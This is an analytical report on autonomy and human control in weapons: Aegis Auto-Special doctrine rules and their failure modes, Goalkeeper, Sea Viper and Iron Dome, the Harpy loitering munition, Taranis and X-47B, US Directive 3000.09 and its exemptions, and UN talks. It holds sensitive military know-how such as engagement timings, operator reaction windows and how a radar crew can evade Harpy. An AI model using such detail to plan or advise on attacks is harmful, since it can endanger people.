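If intelligence warned of missiles that approach from high up and dive, the crew might sensibly delete the height limit. Only the airliner's speed, 20 metres a second below the rule's minimum, would then protect it. Radar measures speed over the ground, so a tailwind of 40 metres a second, which is common at that height, would raise the measured speed to 270 metres a second. The airliner would meet every remaining condition and Aegis would fire on it, although nobody had decided that airliners were targets. Testing the rule on local traffic with the key on red would reveal the mistake only if the wind was strong enough on one of the test days.

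The crew could protect the fighter by excluding the corridor that returning friendly aircraft use, but Aegis would then ignore a missile that came down the same corridor. They could instead require the target to emit a radio signal typical of a missile's radar seeker. The Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range* reported in 1988 that Aegis is supposed to recognise enemy aircraft by their emissions. This requirement would spare the fighter but miss a missile that homes on heat and transmits nothing. The crew could also change the action from Auto-Special to Auto SM, which adds a few seconds but gives a person the chance to remember that a fighter is overdue.

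### Goalkeeper, Ship Self-Defense System, Sea Viper and C-Dome

*Ethical Autonomy*, a 2015 working paper, counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have autonomous modes under human supervision. The public evidence on these systems is very uneven.

**Goalkeeper**, a Dutch CIWS that entered service around 1980, resembles Phalanx but fires heavier 30 mm shells, at 4,200 a minute. Once the crew activate it, it goes from search to kill by itself and then picks the next target. Unlike Phalanx, it can use IFF to rule out friendly aircraft.

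According to unofficial descriptions, Goalkeeper destroys a missile travelling at twice the speed of sound 5.5 seconds after detecting it, opening fire at 1,500 metres and finishing at 300. The missile covers those 1,200 metres in about 1.8 seconds, which leaves an operator about 3.7 seconds to prevent the first shot. A modernised version with better cameras and a new control panel passed its sea trials in 2018. These changes may help an operator recognise a boat or a slow aircraft, but they can hardly help in the 3.7 seconds before the gun fires at such a fast missile.

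On US aircraft carriers and amphibious ships, which do not have Aegis, the **Ship Self-Defense System** does some of what Aegis does on destroyers. It links the ship's radars to its short-range weapons, including the Rolling Airframe Missile, a small missile that spins in flight. As with Aegis, crews control it with doctrine. General official descriptions list uses ranging from recommending when to fire to firing automatically, but no public account covers its settings in as much detail as Scharre's account of Aegis.

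The Rolling Airframe Missile homes on the attacking missile's heat and radar signals and does not need the ship after launch. An Aegis crew can destroy an SM-2 in flight, but the operator of a Rolling Airframe Missile can stop an engagement only before launch.

**Sea Viper** is the main air defence of Britain's six Type 45 destroyers. It links the Sampson radar to Aster missiles, which take corrections from the ship and then find the target with their own radar. According to the Royal Navy, it can launch eight missiles in under ten seconds and guide up to 16 at once. A person could not consider eight targets separately in that time, so the computer must do much of the work of sorting targets and pairing them with missiles. Public descriptions do not make clear whether an operator approves each launch, approves a group of them or can leave the system to fire alone.

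Israel's **C-Dome** is the ship-based form of **Iron Dome**, which has defended Israeli towns against rockets since 2011. Both use the Tamir interceptor, but C-Dome takes its targets from the ship's own radar. Iron Dome's computer predicts where each rocket will land, and the system normally doesn't fire at those heading for open ground. The most important choice, which rockets to let through, is therefore largely automatic, and it depends on a map of protected places that people drew beforehand. Predicting the point of impact is probably less useful at sea, because the ship moves and an anti-ship missile can steer.

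Most published accounts of Iron Dome describe a soldier who has a few seconds to approve a launch, but others describe a system that can work automatically. Most of the public detail comes from the manufacturer, Rafael, and from the press. Iron Dome probably has a person in the loop in ordinary use, but the evidence is weaker than for Aegis, and there is even less evidence about C-Dome.

| System | Main targets | Most automatic mode | Operator's role | Public evidence |
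|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Aircraft, cruise and ballistic missiles | Auto-Special: fires on any track that meets a rule | Writes and activates rules, turns the key, can abort | Good: training texts and an eyewitness |
| Goalkeeper | Missiles, aircraft, fast boats | Search to kill, then the next target | Activates the gun, watches, can stop it | Fair: mostly unofficial |
| Ship Self-Defense System | Anti-ship missiles, aircraft | Fires automatically under doctrine | Sets doctrine; fires on a recommendation or supervises | Fair: official but general |
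| Sea Viper | Aircraft, missiles, drones | Not clear | Supervises; approval of each launch not clear | Poor |
| Iron Dome and C-Dome | Rockets, missiles, drones | Chooses which threats to engage; automatic launch not clear | Approves launches in most accounts of Iron Dome | Poor, especially for C-Dome |

### Approving a shot and approving a rule

The operator's role in the table includes two different kinds of decision. A sailor who approves a shot judges one object, using what is known about it at that moment. A captain who activates an Auto-Special rule approves every shot the rule will later produce, including shots at objects nobody aboard has seen yet. If the rule is wrong, the ship may repeat the same mistake until somebody switches the rule off.

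Scharre nonetheless regards the rule as a real form of human control. He describes doctrine as a way for captains to "predelegate" their decisions, and contrasts this with the Army's Patriot missile system in 2003, whose operators chose among modes that its designers had written years before. An Aegis crew have months to think about a rule, and experienced people review and test it, whereas a decision about a single shot may fall to tired people in a noisy room. Scharre argues that a system following a well-written rule would not have fired on the Iranian airliner that the crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down in 1988.

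Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, are much more pessimistic about air defence in general. They studied 28 systems and concluded that automation had moved operators from active control to passive supervision and left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They think the most important control is what people exercise when using the weapon. It requires people who understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation and can question the system's proposals.

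Aegis crews probably do well on the first of these requirements, since they write the rules themselves. The requirement to understand the situation is much harder to meet with a rule written in advance. In the worked example, the captain could not have known months earlier that one fighter would come home with a broken transponder. Someone at the console has to know this on the day, and under Auto-Special has only seconds to act on it. Scharre's argument is convincing for a mass attack in open ocean, where almost everything fast and low is a missile. It is weaker for a crowded strait, where a rule can apply to many kinds of aircraft that the crew did not have in mind when they wrote it.

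*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, places the important choices even earlier. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a weapon is in service. This is truer of a gun with a few adjustable limits than of Aegis, whose crews can rewrite the conditions before every deployment. But even these crews can use only the measurements that the designers provided.

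Automation could also extend to decisions made higher in the chain of command. *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System* (Sanders, 2009), a thesis by a US Navy officer, proposed turning the rules of engagement for ballistic missile defence into software. The computer would do all the checking and enforcing of the rules, and people would only override it. The thesis is a design proposal and does not describe how Aegis works. Under this design, a government's lawyers and commanders would in effect approve shots in advance, for ships and situations they might know very little about.

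A rule's effect can also change without anyone editing the rule, if the software that supplies its inputs changes. *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* (2026), from Lockheed Martin, which builds Aegis, describes machine learning that improves how the system detects and tracks threats and identifies the best weapon to use. The company also analyses ships' data ashore, and says this work now takes days or hours instead of months. It does not say that the learning software authorises fire. But a doctrine statement acts on tracks, so if an update changes which radar echoes become tracks, or how fast and high they appear to be, the same statement may cause the system to fire on different objects. A crew who tested their rules before the update would need to test them again.

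## What programme records show about Harpy, Taranis and X-47B

An Aegis crew can switch off a rule that is going wrong because the crew, computer and missiles are on one ship, but the people who launch Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, cannot intervene once it leaves its canister. Harpy is one of three unmanned aircraft on the 2013 UN list. The other two, Britain's Taranis and the American X-47B, were experimental jets. The published records of all three are mostly brochures, announcements and press briefings, which tend to describe the planned aircraft as well as the one that flew.

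### Harpy: an attack without approval

Harpy attacks radars on land and on ships, not aircraft. An air-defence battery needs its radar to find aircraft and guide missiles, so a force that destroys the radar can fly past the battery. Even if Harpy homed in on a radar aircraft's signal, it could not catch the aircraft, because a small propeller-driven drone flies at about 50 metres a second and a radar aircraft at around 200.

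Israel Aerospace Industries, which makes Harpy, calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" in its brochure *HARPY* (2025) and claims more than 40 years of operational experience. Most accounts date the first production to the late 1980s, so the 40 years probably include development.

Crews launch Harpy from a canister on a truck or a ship. They can launch several at once to cover an area, and according to Military Periscope's *Harpy lethal UAV*, each one deploys independently without interfering with the others. Harpy then circles while its seeker searches for signals. The seeker only receives, so it does not reveal the drone by transmitting.

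Each type of radar sends out pulses in its own pattern. The seeker measures features such as the frequency, the length of each pulse and the number of pulses a second, and the computer compares them with a library of enemy radars that people loaded before launch. Suppose one entry covers frequencies from 3.0 to 3.1 gigahertz, pulses of 5 to 7 microseconds and 900 to 1,100 pulses a second. (These numbers are invented because the real entries are secret.) A signal at 3.05 gigahertz with 6-microsecond pulses, 1,000 times a second, would match, but an airport radar at 2.8 gigahertz with 1-microsecond pulses would not. If the enemy radar can change frequency, the people who write the library may extend the frequency range down to 2.7 gigahertz, and then the airport radar would fail to match only because of its shorter pulses.

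When the computer finds a match, Harpy flies towards the signal and dives steeply, detonating its warhead at the radar. If the radar stops transmitting, Harpy can break off the dive and go back to circling. If it finds nothing before its fuel runs out, it destroys itself. A radar crew can therefore survive by switching its radar off, but the air-defence battery then poses little threat, which is why air forces speak of *suppressing* air defences as well as destroying them.

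Harpy's design has no step at which a person could approve an individual target. A radar may transmit for only a minute, hundreds of kilometres from the launch site. Asking for permission would need a radio link over that distance, and an enemy could jam it. The designers presumably also thought that a radar signal was distinctive enough to attack without human approval, since buses and ambulances don't send out pulses like those of a missile battery.

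But a match identifies the type of transmitter, not its owner. Armenia and Azerbaijan, for example, have both operated versions of the Soviet-designed S-300 missile system. If two armies use the same type of radar, the pulses may not show which army a radar belongs to, and only the choice of search area protects friendly radars. The seeker also cannot detect people standing next to the antenna.

The delay between decision and attack makes this harder. Harop, a later Israeli loitering munition of similar size, can fly for about six hours at up to 190 km/h. If Harpy had the same speed and endurance, it could spend two hours flying 380 km and four hours searching, and might attack six hours after the last human decision. In that time friendly troops could capture the radar, or a neutral warship with a similar radar could sail into the area.

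Harpy stays in the air for hours, and its crew can launch it without knowing of any particular radar in the area. Its defenders can point out that missiles have homed on radars since the 1960s without causing much alarm. A pilot usually fires such a missile at a radar that is already transmitting, so a person has picked the target. Crews can also fire the American HARM missile towards a suspected site before its radar comes on, but HARM is in the air only for minutes.

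People decide which radars go into Harpy's library, where it searches and when it launches. They cannot intervene after that, so Harpy is an out-of-the-loop weapon in the strict sense. The definition of a lethal autonomous robot that Heyns used fits Harpy better than Phalanx, which a sailor can override from its control panel.

### Harop, Harpy NG and Mini Harpy

People often confuse Harpy with Harop, partly because the names are similar and some writers call Harop "Harpy 2". Harop has a camera and a radio link. An operator watches the picture, chooses the target and can call off the attack. The camera also lets Harop hit a radar that has stopped transmitting, or a target that never transmitted.

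**Harpy NG** ("new generation"), which IAI presented in 2016, works on the same principle as the original, and its operators have no larger part in choosing the target. It has a newer airframe, stays up longer and detects signals over a wider range of frequencies. IAI's 2025 brochure drops the "NG" and describes Harpy as having "longer range and extended loitering capability", so current descriptions of Harpy probably refer to the newer version.

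IAI's **Mini Harpy** combines Harpy's ability to lock on to radars with camera guidance by an operator, according to the defence publisher Janes. It weighs about 50 kg, carries a warhead of 7 or 8 kg and flies for at least 80 minutes. IAI offers operation with a person in the loop or fully autonomous operation "as an option". In a statement quoted by Janes, the company stressed that operators keep control until the last moment and can stop an attack at any stage. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises automatic search and engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types". These statements are consistent only if they describe different settings. If the automatic setting uses the camera, its computer has a harder task than Harpy's, because a parked lorry is much harder to recognise in a picture than a known radar is from its pulses.

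Confusing Harpy with Harop matters most when describing their combat records. IAI claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" for Harpy but names no war, date or target. Harop carried out the better-known strikes by this family of weapons. In April 2016, during fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, a Harop hit a bus carrying Armenian soldiers. The original Harpy could not have done this because it homes on radar signals, which a bus does not emit.

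When India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars in May 2025, press reports named both Harpy and Harop, while Pakistan's military identified the drones it had shot down as Harops. Either weapon can destroy a transmitting radar, so the targets do not show which was used. Harpy has very probably been used in combat, since it has been on sale for decades and IAI describes it as operational with several air forces. But as of 2026 there is little public evidence of particular Harpy strikes, and no way to estimate from it how often the weapon's library match has picked the wrong radar.

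### Taranis: a search that ended with a question

Taranis began in December 2006 with a £124 million contract for a stealthy, pilotless jet about the size of a Hawk trainer. The aircraft was a demonstrator for testing technology, and Britain never planned to put it into service. BAE Systems led the work and expected to fly it in 2010. It first flew on 10 August 2013, for 15 minutes, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *First flight trials of Taranis aircraft*. The UN report that listed Taranis among systems "currently in use" is dated 9 April 2013, four months before that flight.

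The best account of Taranis's test flights is AIN's *Taranis Flight Test Details Described* (2016), an aviation magazine's report of a talk by three members of BAE's test team. Taranis had three flight modes. In *automatic* mode it followed a chain of waypoints, much like an airliner on autopilot, each with instructions for speed, height and turn radius. The second test flight had 47 waypoints. *Manual* mode was a backup for bringing the aircraft home if something went wrong. The team never needed it, but switched it on for 90 seconds to check that it behaved as it had in the simulator.

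In *autonomous* mode, Taranis flew inside a box of airspace and chose its own route while its sensor searched for targets such as vehicles or aircraft shelters. When something matched the criteria set by people, the aircraft sent a picture to the ground station, where a mission commander decided whether the object was a valid target. Taranis set up an attack only if the commander approved. It then assessed the damage and could attack again if the commander authorised it.

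The second series of flights, in the winter of 2013–14, combined these steps in one mission. AIN's *Thundering Success for Taranis UCAV Demonstrator* (2014) lists them from taxiing out to landing, including a simulated attack. BAE's engineering director said the aircraft could create its own path to the target but that the system "seeks approval". The aircraft released no weapons, and AIN understood that a weapons drop was never part of the programme.

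Taranis thus had a person in the loop for every simulated attack. The ground station held a mission commander, a pilot, two operators for the aircraft's systems and its sensor, a flight test engineer, a range safety officer and five technical specialists. An aircraft in service would need fewer people, but its searches would be harder. The team flew Taranis over an Australian desert range, which they chose because it was empty and had little radio interference. Finding a vehicle there is good evidence that the search software worked, but much weaker evidence that it could pick out a military lorry on a busy road.

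Official descriptions of Taranis seem to conflict. When the defence minister Lord Drayson announced the contract, he spoke of delivering weapons to another continent "with almost no need for operator input" (quoted in New Atlas, *England's Taranis to be one of the largest UAVs ever*, 2007). Four years later, the UK Ministry of Defence promised in *New Taranis combat aircraft thunders into view* that crews on the ground would control any such aircraft in service "at all times". The two remarks are easier to reconcile if the first is about flying and the second about attacking. Human Rights Watch (2012) acknowledged the ministry's assurance but still used Taranis as an example of the move towards more autonomy.

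### Could Taranis defend itself against aircraft?

Heyns wrote that Taranis could defend itself against enemy aircraft. If that were true in the ordinary sense, Taranis would belong with Phalanx among weapons that fire on aircraft, so the source of his claim is worth checking.

The claim that Taranis can defend itself against other aircraft does not seem to come from the contract. A report of the award, The Engineer's *Taranis to thunder into the skies*, mentions only the potential to carry weapons for attacking the ground. New Atlas wrote on 6 January 2007, a month after the announcement, that the finished aircraft would be able to defend itself against "manned and other unmanned enemy aircraft". Airforce Technology, a trade website, has almost the same sentence in the present tense, which presents the aim as an existing ability. The wording is so close that one probably copied the other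 or both used the same publicity material.

For Taranis, Heyns's footnote cites a product page on BAE's website. BAE Systems' *Taranis*, a graphic the company made before the flights, says the aircraft will demonstrate that a drone can "fend off hostile attack". This claim is vaguer and does not mention aircraft or missiles. The Engineer's *Out of the shadows*, an article from early in the programme, quotes Chris Clarkson, BAE's technical director for autonomous systems. He said that Taranis needed to be able to route round threats and take evasive action without a human involved, but that people would authorise the use of weapons. "Defend itself" may originally have meant taking evasive action.

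The tests fit that reading. While Taranis was searching in autonomous mode, the team inserted simulated threats, such as a surface-to-air missile system appearing suddenly on its route, to see whether it would steer around them. AIN's accounts of the trials include no simulated fight with another aircraft. BAE's team could not discuss the third series of flights, which ended in August 2015, so they may have simulated one then. They are very unlikely to have demonstrated a real one if the aircraft carried no weapons.

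In 2010 Peter Felstead, then editor of *Jane's Defence Weekly*, told BBC News that air-to-air combat would always need a pilot (*MoD lifts lid on unmanned combat plane prototype*). He gave the example of a reportedly hijacked airliner, which a pilot could fly alongside to look through the windows. "Always" was too strong, but the example is a good one because it concerns identifying the target, which a better missile doesn't help with. BAE's later page, *Taranis*, lists surveillance, marking targets, gathering intelligence, deterring adversaries and strikes "under the control of a human operator", but not defence against aircraft.

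The Taranis programme ended without a successor in service. By 2016 industry and government had spent just over £200 million on it, and BAE hoped for a fourth series of flights. Britain and France planned to use what they had learned from Taranis and the French-led Neuron in a joint combat drone, with demonstrators due by 2025. That plan shrank to studies as France turned to working with Germany. AIN's *BAE Systems Awaits UK Combat Air Strategy* (2018) noted that BAE's work on combat drones had never got past research and development contracts. Shephard's *FIA 2026* (2026) reported that BAE has since proposed a new aircraft, Brontanax, for the Royal Air Force's StormFighter requirement.

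### X-47B: landing on a ship without a pilot

Northrop Grumman built two X-47Bs for the US Navy to test whether an uncrewed jet could operate from an aircraft carrier. A carrier's deck is short, and it moves forward, rolls and pitches while the aircraft approaches. The first X-47B flew in February 2011 from an airfield in California.

On 14 May 2013, five weeks after the date on the UN report, a catapult launched an X-47B from the carrier USS George H.W. Bush off the coast of Virginia. On 10 July an X-47B landed on the same ship and caught the arresting wire, then took off and landed again. The ship and the aircraft used satellite navigation to work out their relative positions, and the aircraft's computer steered it down to the deck. People on the ship watched the approach and could order it to go round again, but nobody flew it with a joystick. On another approach that day, the aircraft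 detected a fault in one of its navigation computers and diverted to an airfield ashore.

On deck, a sailor steered the X-47B with a controller strapped to one arm. In August 2014 it took turns with a crewed fighter taking off from and landing on another carrier, USS Theodore Roosevelt. On 22 April 2015 it took on about 1,800 kg of fuel in flight. The aircraft's computer guided its probe into a funnel-shaped basket at the end of a hose trailing behind a tanker, which human pilots find difficult.

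The X-47B had two bays with room for about 2,000 kg of weapons, but it never fired or dropped one. Unlike Taranis, which in simulation held its fire until someone approved, the X-47B had no targets to look for. It probably ended up on a list of lethal machines because of its shape, its empty weapon bays and the Navy's plan at the time to follow it with an armed or at least a scouting aircraft.

The Navy argued for several years about whether that successor should mainly carry out strikes or surveillance. In 2016 it asked for a tanker instead, and Boeing won the contract to build it, as the MQ-25 Stingray, in 2018. The two X-47Bs did not fly again for the Navy after the refuelling tests. The programme's work on flying from carriers survived in the MQ-25, whose main job is to refuel piloted fighters.

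### Autonomy in flight, in search and in firing

Harpy, Taranis and X-47B can all be called "autonomous" in that they could fly a mission without a pilot, but flying, searching for targets and firing are separate abilities. In the scores below, 0 means that people do the task or the aircraft doesn't do it. A score of 1 means that the machine does part of the task but needs a person's approval, and 2 means that it does the task alone within limits people set beforehand.

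| Aircraft | Flight | Search | Firing | Can it fire on aircraft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Taranis | 2 | 2 | 1 (simulated only) | Never shown |
| X-47B | 2 | 0 | 0 | No |

Some of these scores are debatable. Taranis gets 2 for search because it found and matched targets by itself, but a stricter scorer might give it 1 because a commander had to confirm them. X-47B gets 2 for flight even though a sailor moved it around the deck.

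Adding the scores up would be a mistake. Taranis would get 5 and Phalanx in automatic mode would get 4, because Phalanx is bolted to a ship and scores 0 for flight. Yet Phalanx can shoot down an aircraft without anyone's approval, while Taranis needed approval before a simulated attack. The firing score matters far more than the flight score to a person in the path of a weapon, and it is the hardest of the three for outsiders to check. Anyone can watch a film of an X-47B landing on a carrier, but a film of Taranis making a simulated attack would look the same whether or not a commander had approved it.

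The scores also depend on how the crew use the aircraft, and some are easier to change than others. X-47B would have needed sensors, weapons and years of work before it could search for and attack targets. Taranis already found the target and planned the attack, so its firing score depended on one step in between. Removing that step would not have improved its judgement of targets, but might have required only a software change. IAI sells that change as a feature of Mini Harpy, whose firing score is 1 or 2 depending on which option the crew select.

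## What official rules require of the operator

IAI's customers can choose whether a person must approve Mini Harpy's attacks, and their governments can make rules that limit that choice. The most detailed public rule is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. The department issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and revised it in January 2023.

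*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the 2012 version of the directive defines autonomous weapons and makes most new ones pass a review by senior officials. The directive does not ban these weapons, nor does it require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. The article notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in US defence policy.

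### Definitions and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive classifies weapons by whether the weapon or its operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets by itself, according to the definition quoted in the Harvard International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A defence official quoted by Garamone (2023) in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* said that not all autonomous weapons will use artificial intelligence.

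An "operator-supervised" weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. This is roughly what being on the loop means. Phalanx presumably qualifies, because the definition concerns how the weapon is designed and its panel has an override. But whether the operator can stop it in time can depend on the target. Phalanx may fire a long burst first, which does no harm if the target is a missile but would probably do unacceptable damage to a friendly helicopter.

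The directive's best-known requirement is that a weapon's design must leave room for the people who command and operate it to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic in mid-ocean, knowing that no friendly aircraft is within 50 km, has arguably exercised appropriate judgment over every shot in the next few minutes, but one who does so beside a busy airport probably has not. Because the directive sets no minimum level of judgment, the phrase can cover very different weapons, but an outsider would find it hard to show that anyone had breached it.

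Other requirements are easier to test. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the engagement or get further input from an operator.

### The senior review and its exemptions

A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice: before formal development and before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They consider whether the design leaves room for human judgment, how the weapon has performed in realistic tests, and whether lawyers have cleared it. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the review but not the legal check.

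Several groups of weapons are exempt. The Department of Defense's 2012 text allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on manned installations and manned platforms (ships, vehicles or aircraft), as long as the weapons did not select humans as targets.

The 2023 revision widened this exemption. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), it now covers "onboard and/or networked" defence of crewed platforms, where the older text had only "onboard". Under it, one ship's weapons could presumably protect another ship. A new exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and robotic vehicles on operations. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

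Both exemptions now apply only to "materiel targets", meaning objects, not people. A crewed jet is harder to classify, since the weapon aims at the aircraft but kills the pilot. If the term excluded crewed aircraft, Phalanx would hardly qualify, because none of its engagement criteria distinguish a crewed aircraft from a missile. The drafters almost certainly meant to include shipboard guns, because the exemption fits them so closely, and they probably counted the aircraft as the target.

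### Whether the text changed in 2025 or 2026

The 2023 text was still in force in June 2026. On 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was therefore 3 September.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the pace. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, he asked for safeguards if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). His office listed six questions, including how the update would prevent friendly fire (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). A Senate panel has meanwhile approved its own rules (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

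No new version appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without publishing it. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest that outsiders can check, but it may no longer be in force.

Hegseth has also tried to speed up counter-drone defences, which are among the weapons most likely to fall under the exemptions. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports an October order to do so. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo on the Pentagon's slow procedures for buying and fielding these weapons. It is not clear whether the order or the memo changes the senior review.

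### Three weapons under the 2023 text

Phalanx entered service three decades before the directive, but a new gun like it would be exempt from the review. The gun is autonomous in automatic mode, but a sailor supervises it, people are aboard the ship, and a missile that will arrive in under a minute is a time-critical attack. C-RAM at a base would also be exempt. The 2012 exemption would not have covered the same gun on a ship with no crew, but the 2023 text covers it if someone supervises it from elsewhere.

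A battery of interceptor drones, small aircraft that destroy other drones in flight, is harder to classify. If a soldier selects each target and the interceptor only homes in on it, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no review. If the battery launches at anything that meets its criteria, it is autonomous, and whether it is exempt from review depends on whether the attack is time-critical or a saturation attack. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres a second, detected 20 km away, will take 400 seconds to arrive, so its attack is hardly time-critical. If 40 such drones arrive together, an operator has ten seconds for each, and most people would call that saturation. The directive sets no number of seconds or drones, so officials must decide where the exemption begins.

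The exemption also requires supervision, and nobody can stop an interceptor that loses its radio link and then chooses among several drones. A chain of batteries along a border, meant to catch drones bound for anywhere in the country, would be hard to describe as local defence of an installation. Both systems would probably need the review.

The third case is an unmanned jet with AIM-120 missiles. If an operator selects an enemy aircraft and authorises the shot, the jet is used as a semi-autonomous weapon. But the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the review only if they have no mode designed for autonomous use. A jet with such a mode would seem to need the review even if its commanders meant to leave the mode off. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous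 only because of doctrine and policy.

If the jet hunts aircraft by itself, it clearly needs the review. It may not need it if it fires by itself to protect itself or a nearby crewed fighter while an operator watches. That largely depends on what counts as defence. Shooting down a missile that is about to hit the jet clearly counts, but firing at an enemy fighter 60 km away that has not fired is harder to judge. The US Air Force has pledged that people will decide when its collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), which are jets of this type, use weapons, though the directive alone does not require this.

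| Weapon and use | Class under the directive | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| New gun like Phalanx, automatic, on a crewed ship | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
| Same gun on an uncrewed ship | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No since 2023 |
| Interceptor drone, soldier selects each target | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Interceptor battery, automatic, base under mass attack | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
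| Interceptor that chooses targets after losing its link | Autonomous, unsupervised | Yes |
| Unmanned jet, operator selects each aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Unmanned jet that fires only to protect itself, operator watching | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Probably not |
| Unmanned jet that hunts aircraft by itself | Autonomous | Yes |

The exemptions therefore cover most weapons that can fire on aircraft or missiles without a person approving the shot. They were modest in 2012, when they applied mainly to guns and missiles on ships and at bases. They allow more now that drones are cheap and weapons can also defend uncrewed aircraft.

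### Britain and Israel

The British government says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People may supervise the weapon in real time or set its limits in advance. The Royal Navy's Phalanx would meet the requirement either way, since its crews set the limits on target speed and can override the gun.

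The newest British rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It turns the paper's principles into instructions for people who buy, build and use AI. Each part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for using AI ethically. JSP 936 covers office software as well as weapons, but only if they contain AI. It would cover a drone that has learned to recognise aircraft from pictures, but it might not cover one of the navy's most automatic weapons, a gun whose computer compares a target's speed with a preset number.

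Britain has no official definition of an autonomous weapon. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt one, but the government declined. Without a definition, nobody can check its promise about "fully autonomous" weapons against a particular gun or missile.

Israel, which makes Iron Dome, C-Dome and Harpy, wrote in a 2024 submission to the UN that the existing law of war is sufficient for any future use of lethal autonomous weapons in armed conflict. It added that no rule of international law refers to "human control" over weapons. It said such control can help a force obey the law but is "not an end in and of itself". It also objected to judging a weapon by its capabilities without considering where a force will use it and what people contribute.

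Israel's argument about context applies well to defensive systems, though Israel did not mention them. Iron Dome, for example, fires at rockets whose paths its computer has already calculated. The argument applies less well to Harpy, because the context can change during the hours it spends searching.

### Defensive systems at the UN talks

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, and in their talks they disagreed about whether to cover existing defensive weapons. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing by Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, lists this question among the controversial parts of the definition.

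The 18 December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would probably cover these weapons. A weapon would still count as a lethal autonomous weapon system even if a person had set its target parameters or a force could use it only to damage objects. But the draft also allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later, so a state could still ask for an exemption for ships' guns.

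Under the draft, a weapon would not have been banned just because it was covered, but states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and be able to switch the weapon off in time. Phalanx would do well by these standards because it has a short range, a small magazine and a stand-by mode. The requirement to keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter" is a little odd for a ship, because the perimeter moves with the ship.

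The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, wanted stricter limits. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons aimed at people and restricting the others to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC contrasted these with a bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to civilian use. A missile never becomes a civilian object, so a weapon that attacks only missiles is much less likely to hit something protected.

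Earlier drafts contained such a restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. After the group adopted its report in September, Austria told a meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

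The review conference in November 2026 extended the talks but did not turn them into treaty negotiations. According to JURIST, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary standards, and Russia maintained that existing law was enough. The ICRC (2026) regretted the outcome.

Many states want to go further. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 such states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes them more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. For now, a navy that uses Phalanx, Goalkeeper or Sea Viper has no new international obligation and is unlikely to have one before 2029.

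### Should defensive weapons be exempt?

One argument for exempting them is that destroying a missile kills nobody and may save many of the ship's crew. The engagement lasts seconds and takes place within a few kilometres, so a captain can largely foresee what the weapon will encounter. There are usually few civilians near a warship at sea. Requiring approval for every shot might also lead to deaths, because a sailor facing a fast missile may have only 1.2 seconds to approve. Navies that have relied on such weapons since 1980 are unlikely to accept a treaty that forbids them.

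This argument is strong for missiles, but the weapon responds to measurements, and a friendly jet or an airliner in the same airspace can also meet its criteria. Restricting targets to military objectives by nature governs what the crew intend to hit without helping the radar tell those aircraft from a missile.

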